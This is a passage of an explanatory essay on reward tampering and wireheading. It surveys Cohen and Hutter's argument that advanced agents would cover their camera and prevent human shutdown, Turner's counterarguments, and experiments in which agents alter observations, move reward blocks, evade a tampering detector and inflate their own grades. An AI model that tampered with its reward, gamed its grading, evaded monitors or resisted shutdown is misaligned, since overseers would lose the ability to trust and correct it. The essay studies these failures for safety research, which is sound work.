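The designers don't need to specify a likelihood if the agent can learn how people update its reward function, and if people would update it the same way under the safe policy. In the grid with the parents, the safe policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. An agent that knew she would say "banker" went straight to the money. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, an ordinary learner asked the father because he was closer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but earned 2.45 by the mother's standard. The counterfactual learner asked the mother and earned 5.0.

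The mother's answer was the standard only because the experimenters chose a policy that led to her. A poor choice of safe policy would give the agent a poor goal. The agent may also ignore a correction from its users if they wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

Both designs can require a lot of computation. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that people can modify while the agent is running to be riggable, so the designers would have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The reward tampering paper suggests a compromise that lets people replace a learning process that works badly. The agent would treat changes to its learning process the way the ignoring agent in the grid treated changes to its reward function.

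### Does the goal exist before the evidence?

Choosing whom to ask looks more like managing the news than putting tape on a dust sensor does. The robot with the tape caused the reading it valued, while the robot that asks Ann seems to be choosing its evidence about an already settled question, which job it ought to do. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, calls a related fault "thinkful wishing". Instead of adjusting their beliefs to fit their desires, as in wishful thinking, people adjust their desires to fit the facts, like someone who decides that grapes out of reach weren't worth having.

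However, the robot in the first version of the story has no correct job until somebody names one. Asking Ann causes sweeping to become its goal, so a causal reasoner would also ask her, and doing so would be reward function tampering.

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which description fits learning from people. According to Petersen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that a value learner keeps one fixed goal, such as realising the values described in a sealed envelope, and changes only its beliefs about what that goal involves. *Learning values, or defining them?* warns against assuming there is a true goal to find. Whether a teapot is orbiting between Earth and Mars has a definite answer even if nobody looks. But Argentina beat England in the 1986 World Cup after the referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona scored with his hand, and whether that was a proper win depends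 on what one means by winning. The essay argues that most methods for learning human values define them instead, and that researchers should ask whether the definition is a good one.

The same act can cause an outcome or only change the evidence about it, depending on what the goal is. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that admits users to the secret part of a forum if they know a password. Suppose the bot tells users the password so that it can admit them. If knowing the password gives someone the right to enter, the bot has given them that right. If the forum's owners had already decided who may enter, the bot has only made the password useless as a test of whom they chose. As with the taped sensor, an evidential reasoner that cared about the owners' decision would have no reason to share the password.

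An agent may also be able to change a goal that existed before it acted. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests asking whether an agent would benefit from a magic button that rewrote human brains. An agent whose goal is whatever people will want in the future would benefit, because it could make them want something easy. Pressing the button would change the goal itself, not just the evidence about it. If the goal is instead what people wanted before the agent started, pressing the button achieves nothing.

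Even when the goal is fixed, an agent can choose flattering evidence without reasoning evidentially. The unrestricted chess program's beliefs in B account for its having rigged the sensor, but it updates C as if the reward were genuine. If it used one consistent set of beliefs, the reading would not change its view of the two utility functions, and neither EDT nor CDT would give it a reason to rig the sensor. The students in the cold water made a similar mistake.

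EDT and CDT disagree only if the act is evidence about a goal that it doesn't cause. Suppose the manufacturer chose each robot's proper job before delivery and gave the robots matching habits. Of those meant for sweeping, 90% ask Ann, and of those meant for scrubbing, 90% ask Ben. There are equal numbers of each, and a robot can't tell which type it is. Our robot has only a broom, so it will sweep in any case, which is worth 10 if sweeping is its proper job and 0 otherwise. It already knows what Ann and Ben will say, and walking to Ann costs 1. An evidential robot computes:

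Ask Ann: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

Ask Ben: 0.1 × 10 = 1

A robot that manages the news walks to Ann, because walking to her is evidence that its proper job is sweeping. A causal robot starts from a fixed probability p that its proper job is sweeping. Asking Ann is worth 10p − 1 and asking Ben is worth 10p, so it asks Ben.

The evidential robot is managing the news in Lewis's sense, even though its goal is uninfluenceable. The proof that uninfluenceable learning is unriggable assumes that the agent's policy carries no information about which environment it is in, but this robot's policy does. Direct learning wouldn't solve the problem either, because it stops the robot from changing its goal, but an evidential robot will still give up reward for a sign that the goal is easy.

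## A camera pointed at a display of the score

Ann and Ben could tell the robot its job in words, but many learning agents receive only a number and have to work out what it depends on. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would experiment to find out, and would then tamper with its reward.

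Their main example gives the designers a perfect measure of success. A magic box displays how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be, from 0 to 1. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Raising the number on the box means improving the world, so the designers haven't made Midas's mistake.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

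The agent has no ready-made model of the world, so it must learn how its actions lead to reward. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two models that it should consider. According to the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. According to the proximal model, it equals the number that the camera sees. ("Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means close to it.)

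Bayes' rule determines how observations should change the agent's opinion of the two:

Pr(proximal | data) / Pr(distal | data) = [Pr(data | proximal) / Pr(data | distal)] × [Pr(proximal) / Pr(distal)]

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict every reward correctly, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the data don't change how likely the agent thinks each model is. An agent that initially gives the proximal model a 10% chance will still give it 10% after a million readings.

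The agent can separate the models by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the lens while the box shows 0.6. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The program reads whatever is in the image, so the agent receives 1. Suppose it allows a 0.1% chance that the distal model is right and a glitch produced the 1. Its probability for the proximal model rises to

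0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99

From then on, the agent chooses its actions to maximise the number the camera records. The same could happen with other sources of reward. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an agent receives reward when a camera detects a smile, and the agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens.

Anyone who knows the wiring could predict the result of the test. The reward has to reach the agent through some physical process, and here that process delivers what the camera sees. The designers can't easily arrange a test that comes out the other way. One of the podcast's hosts suggests holding up pieces of paper during training and telling the agent that those readings don't count. Cohen replies that the designers would need a signal to tell it so, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the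 model "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which also fits all the new data. But each exception makes the proximal model more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to examine whether enough exceptions could lead an agent to dismiss that model.

### Six assumptions

The argument rests on six assumptions about very advanced agents. The first four lead to tampering, and the last two make it a catastrophe.

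| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent thinks of explanations for its reward at least as well as a person would | It may never consider the camera |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | It may leave the question open |
| 3. It has no large initial bias against the proximal model | It dismisses that model without a test |
| 4. A test is possible and cheap | It has more to lose than to gain by testing |
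| 5. With enough possible actions, it can probably do anything that theory doesn't rule out | It may be unable to secure its reward for good |
| 6. It can probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | People may be able to stop it |

A simple calculation shows how the second, third and fourth work together. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, while a covered lens would earn 1 if the proximal model is true. Let p be the agent's probability for that model, N the number of later steps it cares about, and c the cost of the test. Testing pays if

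p × 0.4 × N > c

| Agent | p | N | Expected gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans far ahead in the real world | 0.1 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Cares only about its next five rewards | 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Has only ever seen chessboards | one in a billion | 1,000 | 0.0000004 |

If the test costs 1 unit of reward, only the first agent will run it.

Cohen gives the chess program as an example of an agent for which the third assumption fails. "I get reward for winning at chess" is a much simpler model than one with a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. In Hutter's AIXI, each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior probability, so a model that needs 30 extra bits starts out about a billion times less likely. A robot that works among people and machines already has to model cameras and computers to do its job. If the proximal model needs only 3 extra bits, its prior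 probability is 1/9 when those two models are the only candidates. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on how much of the world the agent has to understand, and it is most doubtful for narrow systems.

Designers can most directly undermine the fourth assumption by building a myopic agent, one that cares only about the near future. *MONA* (2025) combines myopic optimisation with approval from an overseer who looks further ahead. In one of its test worlds, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, although the designers want only one box there. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in all the boxes. With two boxes this earns 2 points, minus 0.01 for each step, while the designers would score it 1 − 1 = 0. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so an agent that considers only its next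 reward has no reason to do it. Cohen warns that a horizon may be longer than it looks. If an agent is supposed to care about one hour of reward but could break the clock after an hour and a half, the designers should ask how much it could do in that time.

An agent that knows it no longer sees its rewards can't run the test. Cohen thinks it should hedge by putting a "1" in front of the camera and also improving the world. He expects similar behaviour from the design with counterfactual rewards, which learns only from the rewards it would have received under a safe policy. A safe policy never covers the lens, so the agent can't use those rewards to tell the two models apart.

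The remaining assumptions are easier to accept for a powerful planner, though a design can violate some of them too. Cohen has described a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst prediction among several plausible models. Some model will predict low reward for a plan as novel as covering the lens, so the agent leaves the lens alone, which violates the second assumption. Another of Cohen's designs seals the agent in a room with the person who gives the rewards and ends the run when that person leaves, which is meant to make the fifth assumption false.

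If the last two assumptions hold, the agent has to do more than cover the lens, because people would remove the paper or switch the agent off, and a falling comet might do the same. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to make its camera slightly safer, until none was left for people to grow food. A host of the podcast asked whether the agent would simply alter its own memory to record the maximum reward. Cohen answered that it would still have to stop people from shutting it down.

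In 2022 Cohen also estimated how likely the assumptions were to fail for agents whose builders took no precautions, deliberately erring on the side of optimism. He gave a 40% chance that the second fails for at least 40% of very advanced agents, 30% that the fourth fails for at least 30%, and 25% that the third fails for at least 35%. He gave only a 10% chance that every such agent violates at least one assumption. These numbers are personal judgements, but as in the calculation, the main doubt is whether an agent would find the test worth running.

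### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

De Font Reaulx points out in slides from 2026 that theories of how people and animals act require reward to be both a simple signal that updates the agent and what the agent is trying to achieve. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that reward in reinforcement learning is only the first of these and is "not the optimization target."

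Turner's argument mainly concerns policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a neural network's policy directly and don't build a separate model of the world. In the simplest version, the network's weights w change after each action by the rule

w ← w + α · G · ∇ log π_w(a | s)

Here π_w(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, G is the return that followed, and α sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇ gives the direction to change the weights to make action a more likely. The return only multiplies this change. The rule doesn't require the network to receive the return as an input, represent reward, or plan for it.

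Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. On Turner's account, each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. The robot might instead learn to pursue the reward, but we can't conclude that it will just because reward accompanied every success. If the room had blue walls, they were also present at every success, and few people would expect the robot to start pursuing blue walls.

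If the robot later learns what the button does, it may still leave it alone. Pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, so the robot would then collect less rubbish, and collecting rubbish is what it now cares about. The anticipating agent in the gridworld similarly avoided the user to protect its current goal. Turner also doubts that the robot would press the button by accident often enough to come to value pressing it. Some proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy assume that the agent tries every action, but a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. An agent might therefore never cover its camera, even if doing so would earn the most reward.

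Training that selects for high reward doesn't have to produce agents that seek reward, because it also selects for whatever reliably accompanies reward, such as clean floors. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people don't make that their aim. Turner doesn't rule out reward-seeking, but he expects agents to care about reward only weakly, after other goals have taken shape.

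### Cohen's replies

Cohen's main answer to Turner concerns tasks that an agent must figure out as it goes. One example is an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first attempts at each game to find out what raises the score. Turner's supporters could say that the agent wants success and has learned what success usually looks like. Cohen replies that if the agent uses the score to determine what success is, pursuing success amounts to pursuing reward. He also finds it implausible that an agent could collect far more reward than any person, across many kinds of task, without trying to.

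It also doesn't matter much to Cohen whether we call the observation "reward". A chatbot whose goal is to hear "perfect, that's great" could try to control what its microphone picks up, even if its planning never involves the number in its training program. This makes the argument more general, but the argument still requires the phrase itself to be the chatbot's goal. If the chatbot treats the phrase only as evidence that the user is satisfied, playing a recording of it doesn't help the chatbot reach its goal.

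Cohen told Hear This Idea that evolution is a slow and crude way to select policies. It selects human traits only through how many descendants people have, which takes generations, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can simulate a new situation and adjust the policy in advance. He also rejects the comparison between people and pure reinforcement learners, because people have innate drives that didn't come from reward.

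Cohen and Turner are partly discussing different agents. Cohen's agent is a planner that predicts reward and picks the plan with the most of it, while Turner's is a network that past rewards have shaped. Critics of Turner point out that the second kind can contain the first, because policy-gradient training may produce a network that does its own planning and plans for reward. But even a planner need not pursue its reward signal, according to *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. It discusses agents that can't consult the true reward function and have to learn from experience what to value. Such an agent changes its values when it makes a prediction error,

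δ = r − v

where r is the reward that arrives and v the reward it predicted. Suppose it has learned that a clean floor brings a reward of 1. If it later discovers that the reward depends on a camera reading, the prediction was already correct, so δ is 0 and the reading gains no value of its own. The essay describes this as "finders keepers": the first thing that predicts a reward tends to keep the credit.

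This protection would end once the agent covered the lens while the floor was dirty. It would have predicted 0 and received 1, so δ would be 1, and the agent might credit the paper. If it adds a tenth of each error to its estimate, it would value the paper at 0.1 after one test, compared with 1 for a clean floor, and would need 22 tests to pass 0.9. Cohen's agent became 99% certain of the proximal model after a single test. The slower learner would at first have only what the essay calls a weak wireheading drive, a wish for more reward that competes with other wishes. It might go back to sweeping and never repeat the experiment. The disagreement therefore depends on both whether an agent runs the test and how quickly it lets one surprising result change what it pursues.

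### The dispute since 2025

Language models have weakened one of Turner's original arguments. He had reasoned that an agent early in training has no concept of reward, so training can't reinforce thoughts about reward until the agent already has other goals. But language models are trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In 2025 Turner accepted that this makes it easier for training to reinforce reward-seeking, and said he considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022. He added that models may have picked up the stereotype that clever AI systems always seek reward, and may come to act it out.

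He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce an agent that seeks reward for its own sake, and he has said what would prove him wrong. Given a clear choice between getting more reward and finishing the task, the agent would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. Writing the expected test answers into a program wouldn't count, because a model can do that simply to pass the tests.

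Some researchers reply that this distinction makes little practical difference. A model that does whatever an untampered grader would score highly can be dangerous even if it doesn't aim to overwrite the score, and after training there may be no score to overwrite. Others think the distinction affects how to prevent harm, since protecting the reward signal is more urgent if models will tamper with it. A few find literal reward-seeking quite plausible and compare it to drug addiction in people. Experiments that measure what trained language models pursue are more direct evidence than either side's analogies.

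### Evidence about reward and acts as evidence

The word "evidence" has two roles in this dispute. When the agent covers the lens and receives a 1, the reading is evidence about how the world produces reward. This is ordinary inference, which causal and evidential reasoners carry out in the same way. They could disagree only if the decision to cover the lens were itself evidence about which model is true, and it isn't. Leaving out the cost of the test, covering the lens for one step is worth

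0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64

under both theories, compared with 0.6 for leaving it uncovered. After the test, the agent is nearly certain that the paper causes its reward, and both theories recommend keeping it there.

The test isn't a way of managing the news either. Before running it, the agent expects to become nearly certain of the proximal model with probability 0.1 and of the distal model with probability 0.9, so its average opinion doesn't change. It runs the test because the answer will help it choose what to do next. The agent also knows that the box still shows 0.6, so the paper doesn't give it a comforting belief about the world. It stops caring what the box shows.

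The test shows what produces the reward, but not what the designers meant the reward to indicate. An agent that only maximises reward doesn't need to know what they meant. A direct learner, which treats the designers' intention as a hidden fact, could accept that the camera controls the reward and still conclude that they wanted a better world. Cohen thinks this offers less protection than it seems to. An agent that has to learn both how the world works and what its goal is must also consider that its goal might be the physical signal, and someone has to give it a reason to think otherwise. This is a problem about priors and likelihoods, and replacing EDT with CDT wouldn't solve it.

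The two theories could still disagree about an agent that, unlike AIXI, is part of the world it reasons about. If designers fitted a hidden alarm to the cameras of agents they expected to run the test, an evidential agent would treat its own decision to test as evidence of the alarm, so it might leave the lens alone. A causal agent would cover the lens if it thought the danger was low, because its estimate of the danger wouldn't change with its decision.

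## Tampering learned in small experiments

Turner doubted that a robot would press its own reward button by accident often enough to come to value pressing it. But in a small simulation, an agent may be only a few random moves from such a button. Since 2017, researchers have trained several agents that altered the signal they learned from, and measured how much of the intended task these agents still did.

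### A hand in front of the camera

An early example came from an attempt to do without hand-written reward functions. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had a person watch two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. A neural network then looked for rewards r̂ that would explain the person's choices, on the assumption that

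Pr(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(Σr̂₁) / [exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)]

where Σr̂₁ and Σr̂₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward, while new comparisons kept correcting the predictions. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips.

The person judges only what the video shows. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand in the camera's line of sight, where it looked on the video as if it had a grip. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The post doesn't report how often the robot did this or how long it took to learn to.

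The camera worked properly and the evaluators answered honestly, but the position of the robot's hand caused a misleading picture, which led to a favourable judgement and a higher reward. The hand had much the same effect as a photograph in front of the lens. However, the training did not require the robot to know that there was a camera. Some of its movements happened to line up with the object on the screen, evaluators preferred those clips, and training made the movements more frequent.

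### Tomatoes and a bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a garden in which the agent can alter what it sees. The agent waters a tomato plant by walking onto its tile. Each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so it stays watered for about 33 steps on average, and the agent has to keep walking to look after them all. Its reward at each step is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent steps onto the tile that holds a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head, and every plant looks watered for as long as the agent stays there. A score hidden from the agent counts the plants that are actually watered.

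Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C adjusts its policy directly, and Rainbow is an elaborate form of Q-learning. Rainbow starts with entirely random moves and reduces their share to 1% over the first 900,000 steps, so it has many chances to walk into the bucket. Both agents learned to collect a high reward by altering their observations but did badly on the hidden score.

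Leike and colleagues consider the objection that it is unfair to blame the agents, since they could not have learned from their training data that the tile only changes their view. The tile might have been an ingenious solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler that waters every plant at once, and the observations and rewards would have been the same. The researchers reply that designers often specify rewards badly without noticing, and say they would like agents to follow the spirit of a reward function rather than its letter. They suggest giving agents information about situations other than the one they are in, which is the idea behind decoupled approval.

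### The garden with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the gridworlds as text and gave them to four language models. The models had no training on the task. Each one read the grid as an arrangement of characters, reasoned about it in writing and chose a move, for up to 50 moves per episode. In the tomato garden, they scored as follows:

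| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the bucket. But they told each model only that it was the letter A in a gridworld and could move up, down, left or right. The models also saw their last four observations and moves, but the prompts mentioned neither tomatoes nor rewards. The researchers withheld the task because the gridworlds are well known and a model might otherwise imitate safe behaviour described in its training data. This makes exploitation hard to distinguish from ignorance of the task. A model may have stepped onto the bucket tile to get an easy reward or to explore an unfamiliar symbol. The equal scores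 of Qwen3-235B-Instruct are also ambiguous, because it gained nothing from the bucket but reached only a third of the possible hidden score, so it may not have worked out the task either.

Two other results from the same work make ignorance a serious possibility. In a gridworld with a tile that can shut the agent down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high safety score because it didn't avoid the tile, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. In another gridworld, a boat should sail laps around a track but can also earn points by moving back and forth over a single arrow. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06 without instructions and 21.96 when the prompt told it to complete laps. Because the Thinking model scored 48.42 without being told anything, Çağatan and Zhao conclude that missing instructions are not the main cause of the gap. Yet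 the instruction removed more than half of the difference between the two models' scores, and they didn't repeat this comparison in the garden.

They also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the gridworlds, though not on the garden. In the boat race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started near the bottom on both observed reward and hidden score. After training, their observed reward was about 22, but their hidden score was close to 0 because they had settled on moving back and forth. This is better evidence of what training on a reward does, since the reward now shaped the models' behaviour. But it isn't evidence of tampering, because the boat's reward signal is accurate and the fault is in the rule that awards the points.

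### Rewards stored in movable blocks

In most simulations, the reward reaches the agent through code that nothing in the simulated world can alter. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removed this protection. Its agents move through a three-dimensional world, and all feedback passes through objects in that world called registers. A typical register consists of two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis represents a number. To send a reward, the software places one block at the corresponding distance from the other's original position. The agent then receives the actual distance between the blocks as its reward.

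Agents can push, carry and throw the blocks. Moving the block that the software repositions corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other block corrupts every reading from then on. The researchers know both the number the software wrote and the number the agent read, so they can measure the corruption exactly.

In the task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Standing on a sensor opens the door. Eating the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. An agent trained on ordinary rewards instead went straight to the blocks and moved them, because this changed the reading far more than any apple could. Another agent learned by imitation, with a register that stored the moves a demonstrator would have made. It could in theory have jammed this register to make the demonstrator easier to copy, but it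 gathered apples and ignored the blocks.

Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep its feedback intact. For example, an agent may bump into a block on its way to an apple. They therefore recommend comparing an agent with a baseline agent, both on the corruption it causes and on its success at the task.

### Asking about one action and taking another

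*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested a two-part remedy in this world. The first part, as in *MONA*, is approval. A supervisor who looks further ahead than the agent rates each action, and the agent is trained to maximize only its next rating. The agent therefore has no reason to cross the room to reach a block, but if it is already beside one, pushing it can still raise the rating for that push.

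The other part, decoupling, is meant to prevent this. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. The rating changes only how likely the agent is to choose k in future. It would be simpler to describe each action to the supervisor and wait for a rating before carrying it out. This would have a similar effect, because an action cannot corrupt a rating given before it is carried out, but decoupling lets the supervisor answer after the agent has acted.

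Suppose the supervisor rates gathering apples at 1 and pushing the block at 0, and a push adds 10 to the rating the agent reads. The agent currently takes each action half the time.

| | Average reading for gathering | Average reading for pushing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks about the action it takes | 1 | 10 |
| The agent asks about an independent action | 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 | 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 |

When the agent asks about the action it takes, pushing looks far better than gathering. With decoupling, a push still inflates the reading, but it is equally likely whichever action the agent asks about. The average readings for both actions therefore rise by the same 5 points, and gathering stays 1 point ahead. Its lead would be the same however often the agent pushed.

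The general proof uses the policy-gradient rule, in which each rating changes the network's weights w. Let δ(k) be the honest rating of k and c the amount that the action a adds to the reading. The average change in the weights is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) · ∇ log π_w(k | s)] = E[δ(k) · ∇ log π_w(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π_w(k | s)]

The term with c splits into a product because c depends on a, and a is independent of k. Its last factor is always zero:

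E[∇ log π_w(k | s)] = Σ_k π_w(k | s) · ∇π_w(k | s) / π_w(k | s) = ∇ Σ_k π_w(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so no change of weights can raise them all. Corruption therefore makes individual updates noisier but doesn't push the policy in any direction on average.

In the apple task, Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The returns are the points the agents actually earned.

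| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The baseline agent gained nothing by touching the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so this is roughly the rate of accidents. Learning from approval, even without decoupling, removed most of the tampering. These agents gathered apples until their route took them past a block, and then picked it up. Adding decoupling removed much of the rest, and with policy gradients it brought the rate down to the baseline. Each figure averages only two training runs, but for most agents the tampering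 rate varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs.

Punishing tampering, the obvious alternative, can fail because the agent may learn to evade the detector. The detector was a neural network trained on examples to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. The researchers then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode when the detector was more than 50% confident. The new agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. In 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

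Decoupled approval relies on the assumption that corruption raises the ratings of all actions equally, which may not hold. An assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good, which would raise the rating of persuasion only. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. In the example with the block, suppose that a push adds 10 only if the agent has asked about pushing. If the agent pushes with probability q, the average reading is 1 for gathering and 10q for pushing, so gathering has the higher reading only while q is below 0.1. This agrees with the researchers' unproven guess that the method may still work if the agent seldom tampers at first.

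The method also needs a supervisor that can predict the results of actions nobody carries out. In the experiment, the supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor would make more mistakes.

### Models that grade themselves

The most direct way to give an agent control of its reward is to let it choose the number. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports an experiment with two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have about 8 and 7 billion parameters. They had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. The researchers trained them by a simple policy-gradient method for 500 rounds under three conditions:

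- In the control condition, the model answered and received a reward for the accuracy of its answer.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer between 0 and 1, but the reward still depended only on accuracy.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was its reward.

A short proof predicts that the agent should award itself the maximum grade of 1 in the self-grading condition. If honest work earns at most r on average and a grade of 1 is always available, awarding itself a 1 is better by at least 1 − r, however much the agent cares about the future. An honest grade loses that amount now, and later reward can't make up for it because the agent could have kept awarding itself the maximum anyway.

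On summarisation, Llama's reward under self-grading rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The researchers also measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, it was about 0.92 under self-grading and about 0.55 in the honest condition. Because both conditions used the same prompts, the difference of 0.37 comes from giving the grade control over the reward. The remaining 0.55 is overconfidence that exists even when the grade does not affect the reward. On arithmetic and film reviews, where correctness is clearer, models in the honest condition hardly inflated their grades. Inflation under self-grading was also much lower for film reviews than for summarisation, at about 0.20.

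Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The researchers suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up, but under self-grading a correct answer earned nothing beyond the grade. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and training did not discourage correct answers.

These are small models, and writing a high number is about the simplest form of tampering. But the experiment isolates the cause unusually well, because the two conditions with grades differ only in the link between grade and reward. The researchers caution that separating the grade from the reward may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

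### What the agents need to represent

None of these trained agents needed to know what a reward is, where it came from or what its designers wanted. An agent learning by policy gradients or Q-learning only has to try the tampering act a few times and receive more reward than usual to learn to tamper. The baseline agent disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, which shows how easily this can happen by accident.

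The results therefore support only part of the case for reward-seeking. They count against Turner's doubt that accidents would be frequent enough, at least in small worlds where the signal is easy to reach. But they are compatible with his view that reward only strengthens whatever computations came before it. The agent in the garden may have learned to go to a particular tile without pursuing reward itself.

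*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) tested approximations of Hutter's AIXI, which choose moves by simulating possible futures, in gridworlds of 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 tiles. One blue tile let the agents tamper. Depending on the version, it replaced the reward with the largest whole number the software could safely handle (about 10¹⁶), rewrote the reward function, or made every tile look like gold. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but they took it consistently once they could plan far enough ahead. A trial-and-error learner has to step on the tile to find out what it does, whereas a planner can choose to tamper on its first visit if its model predicts the tile's effect.

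Trial-and-error learners usually pick up behavior that causes their reward, rather than behavior that is only evidence of it. The agent in the garden first steps onto the bucket tile by chance, so the reward that follows is an effect of the step. Like the robot with the tape, the trained agents caused the signal that their training rewarded, and EDT and CDT would recommend the same acts to anyone who valued that signal. The language models tested in the garden without training don't fit this description, because it isn't clear that they valued the signal.

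Uesato and colleagues found an exception while testing decoupled approval with Q-learning. Their test used two actions and the same numbers as the example above. The supervisor rates the desired action at 1 and the tampering action at 0, and taking the tampering action adds 10 to the reading. The agent keeps a running average of the readings for each action it asks about, and it mostly asks about and takes the action with the higher average. At each step, it draws the action to ask about and the action to take independently, but both draws come from the same policy, which changes during training.

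Suppose the agent spends half of its training in a phase where it picks pushing 90% of the time, for both its questions and its actions, and half in a phase where it picks gathering 90% of the time.

| | Question about gathering | Question about pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading while it mostly pushes | 1 + 9 = 10 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Average reading while it mostly gathers | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
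| Average over all such questions | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 |

Gathering is better by 1 in each phase, yet pushing looks better by 5.4 overall. The agent asks most of its questions about pushing while it is pushing a lot, so those questions tend to coincide with inflated readings. The question is only a sign of the inflation, because the policy is a common cause of both, as the player's predisposition is in Newcomb's problem. Uesato and colleagues call this confounding. A learner that goes by the overall averages treats the inflation as an effect of the question, and it ends up taking the tampering action, which does inflate the reading.

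Their correction weights each update in inverse proportion to the probability of asking that question. Rare questions then count for more, both phases contribute equally, and the averages become 6 for gathering and 5 for pushing. This works for a reason that resembles Eells's defence of EDT. An agent that took its current policy into account would learn nothing more about its action from its question. With the weights, the agent gets the right ranking without having to take its policy into account.

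The researchers ran each version of the two-action test 100 times and counted the runs in which the agent favoured the desired action on more than 80% of steps. The agent did so in 98% of runs with the correction, 15% without it, and none when it asked about the action it was taking. In the apple task, leaving out the correction raised the tampering rate for decoupled Q-learning from 12% to 19%.

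## Language models that aim at their grader

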